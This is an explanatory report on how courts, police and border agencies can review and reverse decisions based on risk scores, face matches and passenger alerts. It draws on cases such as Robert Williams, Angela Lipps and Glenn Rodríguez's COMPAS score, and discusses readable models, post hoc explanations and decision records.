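# Explaining and reversing black-box algorithmic decisions in public safety

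## What reviewing and reversing an algorithmic decision involves

Police forces, courts and border agencies use statistical models to help decide whom to arrest, whom to release before trial and whom to stop at a border. The model returns a risk score, a face match or an alert, and an official acts on it. When the result looks wrong, a judge hearing a motion, a defense lawyer, an internal auditor or an ombudsman has to go back over it. Ex post review means examining a particular decision after an official has made it, to find out whether it should stand.

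Reviewing an algorithmic decision is harder than checking a sum because many of the models are too complex or too secret for anyone to follow, and because officials have usually acted on the decision before the review begins. By then, a person may already have spent weeks in jail.

### From input to effect

A model takes input data and returns an output. An official considers that output and makes a decision, someone carries out the decision, and it affects the person concerned. An error can occur at any of these steps. A review has to distinguish the model's output from the official's decision.

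In a pretrial case, court staff enter a defendant's age and criminal record into a scoring tool before the first hearing, and the tool produces two risk scores. The judge decides whether to release the defendant and on what conditions. A released defendant may have to report weekly to a supervision office, and a detained one may lose a job.

In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit, and police sent a blurry still from the store's camera to the Michigan State Police for a face search. According to ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed for Robert Williams, whom Detroit police later arrested, such a system converts the face into a numerical code, compares that code with the codes of stored photographs, and typically lists possible matches in order of confidence. None of them counts as an identification. This search returned an expired driver's license photo of Williams.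 A detective put his current license photo in a six-person lineup and showed it to a security consultant who had seen the thief only in the store's footage. The consultant picked Williams, a magistrate signed a warrant, and in January 2020 officers arrested him in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes it as the first publicly reported case of a false face match leading to a wrongful arrest. The lineup and the warrant application were both chances to catch the mistake, but Williams alleged that the detective left out of the application the facts that would have warned the magistrate.

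In a typical passenger screening system, an airline sends booking and passport details to a border agency before departure, and software compares them with watchlists or with patterns from earlier cases. If the software finds a match, it issues an alert, and an officer decides whether to question the traveler, search the luggage or refuse boarding. The effects can range from a missed flight to a note on file that the next officer will read, and the traveler may never learn that there was an alert.

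### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems by what they allow officials and citizens to do. It calls systems that learn rules from data "glass-box" if experts can still inspect the rules, and black-box if the rules are hard even for experts to inspect, as in face recognition. Secrecy has the same result as complexity for the person under review, since a vendor can withhold even a short formula. A black-box model is therefore one whose reviewers cannot usefully inspect how it turns input into output, because it is too complex, because its owner keeps it secret, or both.

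A readable model is simple enough for a person to follow every step from input to output, as with a published points table. This is a stricter standard than "glass-box". Rystrøm and colleagues point out that a regression with thousands of variables is open to inspection in theory but too large for a person to hold in mind.

When nobody can read the model, a reviewer has to rely on a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the output produced afterwards by a separate method. Some of these methods don't use the model's internals. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites this as one advantage of counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output.

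An explanation made from outside a model can be wrong about how the model works. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually did. Suppose a reviewer is told that a person's arrest record raised their score, when the model had relied on their home address. The explanation is clear and plausible, but it would lead the reviewer to check the arrest record instead of the address. A convincing explanation is not necessarily faithful. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, cite earlier experiments in which explanations raised people's trust in a model even though they misdescribed how it worked.

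An explanation can also cover either the whole system or a single decision. An explanation of the system describes how the model treats everybody, including its inputs, weights, and error rates in testing. An explanation of a single decision describes why this person got this output. A reviewer can work out the second from the first and the person's own data if the model is readable, but not if it is a black box. An error rate measured over thousands of searches doesn't show whether this match was one of the errors.

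### Explaining an output and justifying a decision

An explanation gives the reason the model produced its output, while a justification gives the reason it was right to act on that output. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adopts this distinction and ties it to the legal distinction between how and why. Explanation and justification are easy to confuse in practice, partly because of the vocabulary. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) finds that "explainability" is used for both the technical workings of a system and the norms and reasons behind its decisions.

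The case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, shows that explaining an algorithm's output may not justify the decision based on it. Sottile, in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, reports that police in West Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a bank fraud case and searched for the face on a fake ID using Clearview AI, a company with billions of photos scraped from the internet. The search produced a potential suspect "with similar features to Angela Lipps". West Fargo passed this to detectives in neighboring Fargo, who wrongly assumed that the surveillance photos had been searched too. A faithful explanation of the match might be that the two faces are alike, but that would not justify arresting a woman who lived more than 1,000 miles away. Fargo police said that they had also taken investigative steps independent of AI, while Lipps's lawyers said that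 they had seen no attempt to find out whether she had ever been in North Dakota.

A federal judge in Kentucky made the same distinction in November 2026. Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after a face match, and he sued the detective. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge was refusing to dismiss the suit, so Vizcay Osorio must still prove that the detective relied on the match alone.

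A decision can also be justified when nobody can explain the algorithm's output. If an unexplained match leads police to a suspect whose fingerprints turn out to be on the stolen goods, the fingerprints can justify the arrest. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) raises the possibility that officials and affected people may disagree about what counts as a good justification. It leaves open whether the explanation that helps someone decide to challenge a decision is enough for the review that follows.

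### A readable model: the Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points table that US courts use before trial. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization, created it in 2013. The organization's researchers began with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, according to *Pretrial Readiness* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that supports courts using the tool. The researchers could analyze only about half the cases, because in the rest the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete.

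The tool estimates how likely a released defendant is to miss a court hearing, to be arrested again, and to be arrested for a violent offense. It uses nine factors, four of which also feed two combined entries: age with current violent offense, and misdemeanor with felony convictions. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the points:

| Factor | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
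|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offense is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offense is violent and age 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions: one or two / three or more | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
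| Missed hearings in past two years: one / two or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

Staff convert the totals for missed hearings and new arrests into separate scores from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. They convert the violent-arrest total into a yes-or-no "violence flag", which is "yes" at four or more points.

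Suppose a man of 22 is arrested for a nonviolent offense. He has another charge pending, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed hearing last year. On the missed-hearing scale he gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, which converts to a score of 4. On the new-arrest scale he gets 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, which converts to a score of 5. His violent-arrest total is 2, which is too low to trigger a flag.

To turn the scores into a recommendation, each jurisdiction writes its own matrix, a grid that matches pairs of scores to levels of release. In Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)*, scores of 4 and 5 put the man on Release Level 3, with weekly check-ins. The county also publishes percentages based on past outcomes, which help put the word "risk" in perspective. A person with his new-arrest score is 74% likely to stay arrest-free, and a person with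 the top score of 6 is 70% likely to.

Now suppose he missed last year's hearing because he was in another county's jail that day. Under APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff must not count a failure to appear that happened while the person was in custody. Without the missed hearing, his totals fall to 2 and 6 and his scores to 3 and 4, which puts him on Release Level 2 in the Boone County grid, with check-ins at least twice a month. Anyone with the table, the matrix and the court record can find this error and show exactly what it changed without using a post hoc method.

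Reading the arithmetic does not settle whether the judge's order was right, because the judge keeps full discretion and the matrix is local policy that has changed over time. The earliest courts to adopt the PSA used a "Decision Making Framework" that matched scores and charges to a recommended decision. New Jersey's version, as Yacoby and colleagues describe it, recommended no release for a murder charge whatever the scores. In 2018, Arnold Ventures replaced the framework with a matrix that applies only once a judge has decided to release. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* now urges courts to drop detention recommendations and automatic increases for serious charges. It is mainly for early adopters that had not yet updated their practices, so a reviewer has to find out which version the court was using on the day of the order.

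### Three kinds of reversal

"Reversing" an algorithmic decision can mean withdrawing the output, revoking the decision or undoing the effects. Withdrawing the output means correcting or deleting the score, match or alert so that nobody relies on it again. Revoking the decision means cancelling the official act that followed, such as a release condition, warrant, charge or refusal of entry. Undoing the effects means putting the person back where they would have been without the decision.

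Completing one step does not bring about the next. If court staff correct the 22-year-old's scores after the hearing, he still has to report every week until a judge changes the order.

Williams got the output withdrawn and the decision revoked. By his account, Detroit officers admitted that the computer had got it wrong, and WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement* records that the county prosecutor dismissed the case. But he had already spent the 30 hours in a cell, and his daughters had watched the arrest. In 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to change how its police use face recognition, as White reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). The payment is compensation, which legal systems offer when they cannot undo the harm.

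Reversal can also be partial. The court dismissed the charges against Lipps in December 2025, after she had spent more than five months in jail, but it did so "without prejudice", which leaves prosecutors free to file them again, and Fargo police said the case was still open. By then, she had lost her home, her car and her dog, WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026) reports. McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026) reports that she has since sued. Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police arrested in 2024 after a "93% match", had a fuller reversal. Prosecutors dropped the charges and his record is now clear, according to WUSF's *An AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026). Even an order to expunge a record may not remove every copy. Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father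 his freedom* (2026) shows a police report on another wrongly arrested man that still existed after a judge ordered the case expunged.

### The order of a review

A review has six steps, taken in order because each relies on the one before. For example, an explanation computed from the wrong input explains an output that the model never gave. A reviewer with strong outside evidence can still skip ahead. Bank records placed Lipps in Tennessee at the time of the crimes, and they cleared her without an explanation of why the search had picked out her face.

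1. **Reconstruct.** Establish what went into the model, which version ran, what came out, who saw it and what they did next. In Fargo this step alone exposed a serious fault, that the surveillance photos had never gone through the search.
2. **Obtain disclosure.** Demand whatever is missing from whoever holds it. This can be a fight: Williams's lawyers told WXYZ that police and prosecutors withheld evidence despite repeated requests and court orders. Some of it may not exist, and as *Record Sufficiency* observes, nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded.
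3. **Explain.** For a readable model, redo the arithmetic. For a black-box model, apply a post hoc method to this one output.
4. **Test the explanation.** Check whether the account is faithful to the model before anyone relies on it.
5. **Weigh the evidence.** Ask whether the decision was justified, counting facts that the model never had. Information that explains nothing can matter here too; *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* gives the example of how uncertain the model was about the case.
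6. **Reverse and repair.** Withdraw the output, revoke the decision and undo what can still be undone, then look for other people whom the same fault has touched. Detroit's settlement with Williams requires an audit of every case since 2017 in which its police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

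## How opacity blocks review, and when an agency can avoid it

A reviewer may be unable to learn how a model reached its output because the model is too complex for anyone to follow, because its owner keeps it secret, or because the reviewer lacks the training to understand a description of it. Each obstacle calls for a different response. A court order can end secrecy, but it can't make a complex model easier to follow, and a defense lawyer who gets access to the source code may still need an expert to read it.

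### Complexity, secrecy and lack of expertise

A model's own complexity can make it opaque. A machine-learning model derives its rules from past cases. It can contain thousands to millions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, according to Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency*. An engineer can print out every parameter and still be unable to say why one person scored 8 and another 3. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of intersecting rules can also exceed human understanding, even when a programmer wrote each one.

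Secrecy is a vendor's or an agency's choice. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, identify two usual defenses of it: that people would game the system if they knew how it worked, and that disclosure would give away trade secrets.

Opacity caused by lack of expertise depends on who is reading. Affected people and judges are rarely statisticians, and Pamuk argues that officials often do not understand the systems they use either. Officials hire experts from AI developers, often the same firms that designed the tools, so reviewers who rely on those experts depend on people with an interest in the answer.

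Disclosure alone does not solve this problem. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a screening tool to estimate the risk that a child is being maltreated, and it has published much of the tool's data and method. Researchers have still reached different conclusions about whether the tool is biased, as Pamuk recounts. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and an evaluation that the county commissioned found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the predictions, and these disparities had less effect on decisions only because call screeners mistrusted the tool. A parent whose child got a high score cannot settle that disagreement.

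An explanation can also be clear and still make no sense to the reader. A parent who learns that their zip code or shopping habits raised the score still doesn't understand why those facts should count.

### What each obstacle blocks

To decide whether an output deserves any weight, a reviewer has to answer four questions: were the data right, was the rule acceptable, did the model apply it correctly, and did the model leave out anything relevant? The three obstacles affect these questions differently.

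| Question | Complexity | Secrecy | Lack of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the data right? | Reviewer can check the inputs, but not easily whether a mistake changed the output | Secret inputs block the check; secret weights hide the effect of a mistake | Seldom an obstacle, because people know their own history |
| Was the rule acceptable? | No rule short enough to judge, though aims, training data and error rates remain open to scrutiny | Blocks the question for everyone outside | Reader cannot judge a statistical rule without help |
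| Did the model apply it correctly? | Little obstacle if someone can rerun the saved model | Outsiders cannot rerun it | Reader needs a technician |
| Did it leave out anything relevant? | Easy to check with a list of named inputs, hard with images | Blocks the question if the list is secret | Seldom an obstacle |

A technician can check a complex model's calculation without understanding the model. If the agency kept the inputs and the exact version of the software, the technician can run the same data again and see whether the same score comes out. This test finds copying errors and software faults, but it does not show whether the model should have treated the person that way.

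The question about missing facts is often the easiest for the affected person to answer. ProPublica reports that TIGER, a risk assessment tool in Louisiana's parole system, takes no account of prisoners' efforts to rehabilitate themselves. Before his hearing, prisoner Calvin Alexander had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Anyone with the list of inputs can see that none of this affected his score, even without knowing the formula.

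Secrecy is the most damaging of the three because it can keep reviewers from answering any of the four questions. It is also the only one the owner could remove immediately.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

In July 2016 New York's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez. He had been arrested at 16, convicted of second-degree murder for his part in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead, and imprisoned since his teens. In prison he had trained service dogs for wounded veterans, volunteered for a youth program and gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. The defense lawyer Rebecca Wexler told his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

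The board wrote that it was concerned by Rodríguez's "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct". COMPAS is a risk assessment tool that the company Northpointe sold to the state. It combines answers to a standard survey into scores. Northpointe treated the weight of each answer and the model that combined them as trade secrets, so neither Rodríguez nor the board knew how the tool had reached his score.

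Rodríguez knew the answers on his form and disputed one of them. New York's version of COMPAS used two inputs on prison misconduct. One was the official disciplinary record, and the other was the evaluator's answer to question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" His evaluator had ticked "yes", although his disciplinary record had been clean for a decade.

Ordinarily, a prisoner could get no further than that. Without the weights, nobody could tell how much the answer had raised the score, if at all, and officials could dismiss the error as trivial. Rodríguez got further because he had been in prison long enough to know men with similar backgrounds, who let him see their results. He said he found one whose answers matched his own except on question 19. When staff then reassessed another man and changed only that answer from "yes" to "no", the man's score fell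 from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

Working by hand and without access to the model, Rodríguez had found a single change that produced a very different output, which is what a counterfactual explanation is meant to provide. The reassessment is his better evidence because it compares two scores for the same man. It still does not give the exact effect on Rodríguez's own score, because a formula can give the same answer more weight for one person than for another, depending on their other answers. Only Northpointe could have run his form again with question 19 changed.

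Rodríguez also had evidence against the rule itself. Some men who had been violent within the past two years had low misconduct scores because their evaluators had ticked "no". That suggests an evaluator's opinion could outweigh the official record, which is a strange way to measure misconduct. But he could not find out how the tool weighted the two inputs or ask Northpointe to justify the weighting.

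He complained in writing, and in September 2016 the rehabilitation coordinator agreed that the answer "should be changed" before his next hearing. No new assessment followed. He wrote to lawyers and filed a formal grievance, but the score did not change.

In January 2017 Rodríguez went before the board again with the same "high risk" score, and this time the board granted parole. One commissioner remarked that he had been 16 at the time of the crime and was still young enough to rebuild his life. The score evidently did not decide the matter by itself, but the board had named it as a significant concern in July, and a corrected score might have freed him six months earlier. Rodríguez could show that the input was wrong and had probably affected the score, but not that the error had caused the refusal. He got a better decision from a new hearing, and the score was never withdrawn.

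New York kept using COMPAS after his release. Six years later, the law professor Martha Rayner was still criticizing the secrecy around the parole board's use of it, according to Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023).

### Passenger alerts and the EU Court of Justice

Rodríguez could compare his form with other prisoners' forms, but an airline passenger who sets off an alert has no similar records to compare. Europe's highest court has considered how this affects the right to go to court.

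The EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive requires member states to collect airlines' booking files and screen them for signs of terrorism and serious crime. A file can include a passenger's seat, luggage weight, payment details and meal requests (Kuşkonmaz, 2023, *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*). Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organization, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the national law implementing the directive, and the court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

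The CJEU's judgment in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) describes a two-stage screening process. A national Passenger Information Unit first uses a computer to compare passenger files with databases or with "pre-determined criteria", which are patterns set in advance. If this produces a hit, an officer must examine it individually before the unit passes the passenger's data to the police or another authority. The officer's check is essential because, as the CJEU acknowledged, the automated stage produces a fairly substantial number of false positives.

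In paragraph 194, the CJEU held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". This part of the reasoning rests on the directive's wording, because criteria that change during use are not set in advance.

In paragraph 195, the CJEU added that the opacity of such a system might make it impossible to understand why the program had reported a hit. An officer who does not know what triggered an alert cannot check whether the suspicion has any basis. The opacity may also deprive the passenger of the effective judicial remedy that Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. The CJEU was particularly concerned about discrimination. A passenger who suspects that the system singles out people of a certain origin cannot argue the point if nobody can explain how it selects people.

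Under the judgment, a passenger must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to sue, but need not see the criteria themselves during the administrative stage. If the case goes to court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs operate, and the passenger must be able to do the same unless state security is at risk. The CJEU also said that criteria must take account of exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances, which affects what a model may leave out.

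Scholars disagree about how much machine learning the judgment forbids. Kuşkonmaz calls it a "de facto ban" on machine-learning algorithms. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, reads it more narrowly, although he had earlier worked on a similar case against the directive and thought the CJEU should have struck it down. He thinks the prohibition covers systems that change their own criteria without human involvement, systems too opaque for an effective remedy, or both. An agency might avoid the prohibition by using a system that learns under human supervision or one whose decisions can be satisfactorily explained.

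The narrower reading fits the text better. If an agency trains a model once, has people approve it and locks it before use, the model does not modify itself, so paragraph 194 would not clearly cover it. Paragraph 195 would still count against the model if nobody could explain its hits, though the CJEU wrote there only of what opacity "may" do. The judgment also interprets one directive and does not set a general rule for police or courts. It did not resolve a dispute about a particular alert, because the case began as a challenge to a law. A reviewer examining a European passenger alert should ask who set the criteria, whether they have changed since, and whether anyone can state the reason for the hit.

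### Buying a readable model instead

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that agencies should not use black-box models for most high-stakes decisions. She objects to the usual remedy of keeping the black box and adding a method to explain it, which she thinks is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. Developers should instead design models from the start that people can understand, she argues. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same recommendation to public bodies, both for technically opaque models and for those that are merely proprietary.

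*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) notes that machine learning developed around tasks such as reading handwriting and placing online advertisements, where a single mistake does little harm. It doubts that a black box is ever necessary for high-stakes decisions, and observes that most people who use machine learning do not even try to build a readable model.

The main objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate. How much accuracy is lost, if any, depends on the data. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, accept that the most accurate algorithm sometimes cannot be readable, and argue that agencies should face that trade-off openly. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) suggests a way to tell when the loss is likely to be small. A simple model has a good chance of matching a complex one if a few numbers can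 capture most of the useful information in the data. Even then, those numbers can be hard to find, and in some cases an equally accurate simple model may not exist.

Pretrial risk assessment looks like a case where an agency can avoid opacity. The data are mostly counts of convictions, charges and missed hearings, and the Public Safety Assessment already reduces them to nine factors. An agency can check by building an interpretable model and a black-box model and comparing them on the same past cases. An agency that has never done this has little basis for claiming that it needs a black box.

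A small loss of accuracy may also be worth accepting. Suppose a black-box model classifies 7,100 of 10,000 defendants correctly and a points table classifies 7,000, but clerks entered the wrong criminal record for 200 of the defendants. Those 200 people could use the table to show exactly how the mistake changed their scores. With the black box, they would be in Rodríguez's position, and most would not have friends with matching forms to compare with their own. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the inputs are wrong and how much harm a wrong score does, neither of which overall accuracy measures.

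Readable models have limits too. A defendant can check every step of a points table and still object that it ignores a new job or a completed course of treatment. Switching to a readable model also comes too late for anyone whom a black box has already scored, because the new model will not show how the old one scored that person. For past decisions, a reviewer often has only a post hoc explanation to work with.

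### Opacity as the decision-maker's choice

Cofone and Strandburg argue that opacity is often deliberate and that the stated reasons for it deserve suspicion. They treat it as a principal-agent problem, in which someone acting on another's behalf has interests of their own. Here, the agency and the vendor that builds its system both act for the public. Secrecy may protect the public from cheats, but it can also protect the agency or the vendor from embarrassment, and an outsider cannot tell whom it protects without seeing what is hidden.

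They set four conditions for gaming to be a serious risk. The inputs must be imperfect stand-ins for what the agency wants to know. People must be able to change those inputs, and easily enough to be worth the effort. The change must also improve the score without making the person more deserving of a good decision.

Few inputs to a criminal risk score meet all four conditions. Nobody can change their age or their past convictions. A defendant who attends every hearing to keep a low score is doing what the court wants. Question 19 would also have been hard to game, because the evaluator answered it, not the prisoner. In passenger screening, however, a smuggler who knew which booking patterns caused alerts could book differently. An agency in that position can still show the criteria to a court or an auditor, much as the CJEU required.

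Cofone and Strandburg ask whether a company needs trade secrecy to recover its development costs. If an agency commissioned the system, the contract price already covers those costs, and if the agency built the system itself, the public has paid them. They see a real concern only where a company sells a largely standard product to many buyers, as Northpointe did with COMPAS. Even then, disclosure can be limited to certain people or details.

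Competitors' behavior supports their doubts. Washington Monthly compares two programs that analyze small or mixed DNA samples. The developer of TrueAllele told courts that releasing its source code could ruin his company. The developer of its main rival, STRmix, let defendants examine the code under a protective order, which limits how they may use it, and STRmix claimed 54 percent of the US market. Secrecy has also hidden information that mattered to defendants. New York City's medical examiner fought for years to withhold the code of a program the office had developed with public money. After a federal judge ordered the code released to one defendant, expert witnesses found an undisclosed function likely to help prosecutors.

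Cofone and Strandburg propose that agencies first disclose error rates by type and group, because these figures reveal no trade secret and help nobody cheat. If the errors fall much more heavily on one group, or mostly in one direction, the agency would have to justify itself or disclose more. This could expose a biased system, but it would probably not have exposed the error on Rodríguez's form, since one wrong tick does not show up in statewide figures. A person in his position needs information about their own case, especially the inputs and what the score would have been with one of them corrected.

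### Images and faces

An agency that wants a readable model for images may not find one. Babic and colleagues include computer vision among the fields where models are too complex for people to interpret, and they think simple substitutes may be impossible there. A points table works because each row means something, such as a prior conviction, but a color photograph of one million pixels consists of three million numbers, none of which means anything by itself. A table that gave points for each pixel's brightness would be useless for recognizing a person and no easier to read than a neural network.

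The same reasoning applies to face recognition, where a police force can choose an interpretable system only if one is available. Rudin is more optimistic about computer vision in general, and says interpretable models could replace black boxes there. But that does not show that an interpretable face search system exists that is as accurate as current ones.

The agency can still decide not to run face searches, or to run them only for certain crimes, and it can refuse to seek a warrant without independent evidence. In the Williams and Lipps cases, checking where the suspect had been on the day of the crime would have helped more than a readable model. A face match is also easier to test than a risk score in one respect, because the person in the picture either is or isn't the suspect, and evidence from outside the model can often settle that.

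### Justifying decisions instead of explaining outputs

When no readable model is available, many researchers and lawmakers turn to post hoc explanation. Some methods work on models already in use, and Pamuk notes that counterfactual explanations are fairly easy to communicate.

Babic and Cohen call such explanations "fool's gold". A common method fits a simple formula to the black box's behavior on cases similar to one person's, then presents the formula's weights as the reasons for the output. But the black box never used that formula, and a different one might fit equally well. Babic and Cohen conclude that the method does not reliably reveal the actual reasons and gives people poor guidance on what to do next. A reviewer can test whether a given explanation fails in this way, but even one that passes would not justify the decision.

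Babic and colleagues therefore propose that agencies justify their decisions instead. They borrow philosophy's distinction between a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, and a normative reason, which makes the act right. If a man donates blood only to get a free test for a disease he suspects he has, his motive explains the donation but does not justify the risk to patients. They argue that post hoc explanations are meant to give motivating reasons but don't, and that people who suffer a bad decision are owed normative ones.

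They base this on the appeal court, where a judge takes the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the stated reasons are sound in law, without trying to find out what went on in the trial judge's mind. They also point to paracetamol, which doctors prescribed for decades without fully understanding how it works, because testing and experience had shown that it does. They argue that people can trust a model without an explanation if it is reliable and its use is ethically defensible. They still favor readable models for critical decisions where they are feasible.

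The comparison with an appeal is weaker when the facts are in dispute. Rodríguez's complaint was about a fact, and a court that accepted the survey answers as given would not have considered it. An appeal judge can also examine written reasons, which a risk score lacks. Proponents of the comparison make an exception for a trial judge who took a bribe, because the real motive then matters. An equivalent fault in a model would be hidden reliance on a forbidden characteristic such as race. Outcome statistics might reveal this across many cases, but finding out whether it affected one person would require some account of how the model produced that person's output.

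The paracetamol comparison has a similar gap. Trials show that a drug works for most patients, but a patient who reacts badly still needs a diagnosis. Similarly, a defendant whom a validated model has scored wrongly still needs to know what went wrong in their case.

Justification can nevertheless help an individual if it concerns the decision and not only the system. If the parole board had been required in July 2016 to justify its concern about misconduct from the facts alone, it would have had to explain how a man with no infractions in ten years posed a disciplinary problem. Rodríguez could have responded without knowing the system's weights. Babic and colleagues do not settle when agencies should owe people such a justification. They suggest that a person might have to apply for one for many decisions, while sensitive decisions would require one automatically.

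Pamuk instead shifts the focus from the individual to the system. She argues that counterfactual explanations make people dependent on the state, which tells them what to change without letting them question the rule, and that technical transparency makes them dependent on experts. She proposes a "system-level justification", in which officials publicly explain and defend why they built the system, what they told it to optimize, how they trained it and whom it benefits or harms. Citizens could then challenge those choices through hearings, legislatures, protests and the press.

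One of Pamuk's examples is "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department policy announced in March 2025, under which an AI tool reviews foreign students' social media posts for signs of support for terrorist groups. The press reported 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half, and the students were given no evidence or grounds. A counterfactual explanation might tell a student that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted two phrases. That would teach other students to censor themselves and would not show whether the policy was defensible. Pamuk would ask the government how it defined support for terrorism, whose speech it used to train the tool, and how many mistaken revocations it would accept to catch one real sympathizer.

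These are good questions about the policy, and a scoring table would not answer them. But suppose a student had quoted a slogan to criticize it, or the tool had analyzed the account of someone else with the same name. Even if the government fully and honestly defended the whole system, the student would still need to know which post had led to the revocation, whether she wrote it, and who had checked.

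## Records that let a decision be reconstructed

A student who loses her visa over a post can find out which post it was and who checked it only if someone recorded this at the time. Explanation methods can't replace that record. They all examine a model or feed it inputs and observe the outputs, so they need the model that produced the original output and the data it received. If the agency has since replaced the model and updated the student's file, the method will still run, but it can at best explain how the new model treats the new file, rather than the output the agency acted on.

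### The reviewability framework

In 2021 Cobbe, Lee and Singh proposed reviewability, a framework for deciding what to record. It draws on administrative law, where courts have long reviewed how human officials reach decisions. The framework treats algorithmic decision-making as a process that involves people as well as software, starting before the decision itself and continuing after it. An agency should divide that process into stages and work out what a later reviewer would need from each. Glenn Rodríguez's parole case shows what the stages cover.

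- **Commissioning.** The agency records why it wanted a system, what it considered instead and what the contract allows. For Rodríguez, this could have shown whether New York ever asked Northpointe for access to the weights.
- **Model building.** The developer records where the training data came from, what the model was meant to predict and how it performed in tests. This would bear on his complaint that an evaluator's opinion could outweigh the official disciplinary record.
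- **Decision.** The agency records the inputs, the output and what the official made of it.
- **Follow-up.** The agency records complaints, audits and corrections, and what came of them. An entry with a name and a deadline might have exposed the failure to correct question 19 before Rodríguez's next hearing.

A log of the model alone would cover only part of the third stage. It would record that the evaluator ticked "yes", but not what the board understood the score to mean or why the correction stalled.

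*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes a similar criticism of ordinary system logs, which record details such as inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors. It argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor handovers or weak oversight. It therefore proposes also logging when authority passes from one party to another, what checks people made and who owned the final decision. The Lipps case supports the point about handovers, because a one-line note from West Fargo listing the images searched could have corrected the Fargo detectives' mistake. The proposal has had little testing. The paper illustrates it only with an invented hiring process and one public dispute involving Air Canada.

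A decision can be reviewable without a record of everything, and Cobbe, Lee and Singh say the right amount depends on the context. Restraint is sensible because each extra record about a person could be leaked or misused.

### What the record of one decision needs

For a single decision, a reviewer needs eight items. Each answers a question that usually cannot be answered any other way.

| Item | Question that becomes unanswerable without it |
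|---|---|
| Inputs as received, and their source | Did the model have the right data, and if not, where did the mistake come from? |
| Model version | Which model produced this output, and can anyone still test it? |
| Settings and threshold | Did the person's data cause the alert, or had someone lowered the bar? |
| Raw output | How close was the case to the threshold? |
| What the official saw | Did the official know how strong or weak the result was? |
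| The official's reasons | Did the official consider anything besides the output? |
| Action taken | What is there to revoke or repair? |
| Time of each step | Did the official check the output before acting on it, and which version was running? |

Keeping the input data as received matters because many databases overwrite old values. If an agency stores only a link to someone's file, a reviewer who opens it later sees the current version, including any corrections made since the decision.

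The record needs to list the software's raw output separately from what the official saw on screen. Software may display both 0.71 and 0.99 as "high", and an official who saw only that word could not have known that one case had barely passed the threshold. A screenshot or saved copy of the page shows what information the official was given.

Reasons are most useful when the official writes them before anyone complains. An official who writes them afterwards knows what the complaint is about and can honestly misremember a quick glance as a careful check. The timestamp lets a reviewer see whether the official wrote the reasons before or after the complaint.

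### The replay test

Rerunning a saved model on its stored inputs also tests whether the record is good enough to reproduce the output. The test needs the original settings. Technicians should run it several times, because the pattern of results helps explain any mismatch with the raw output in the log.

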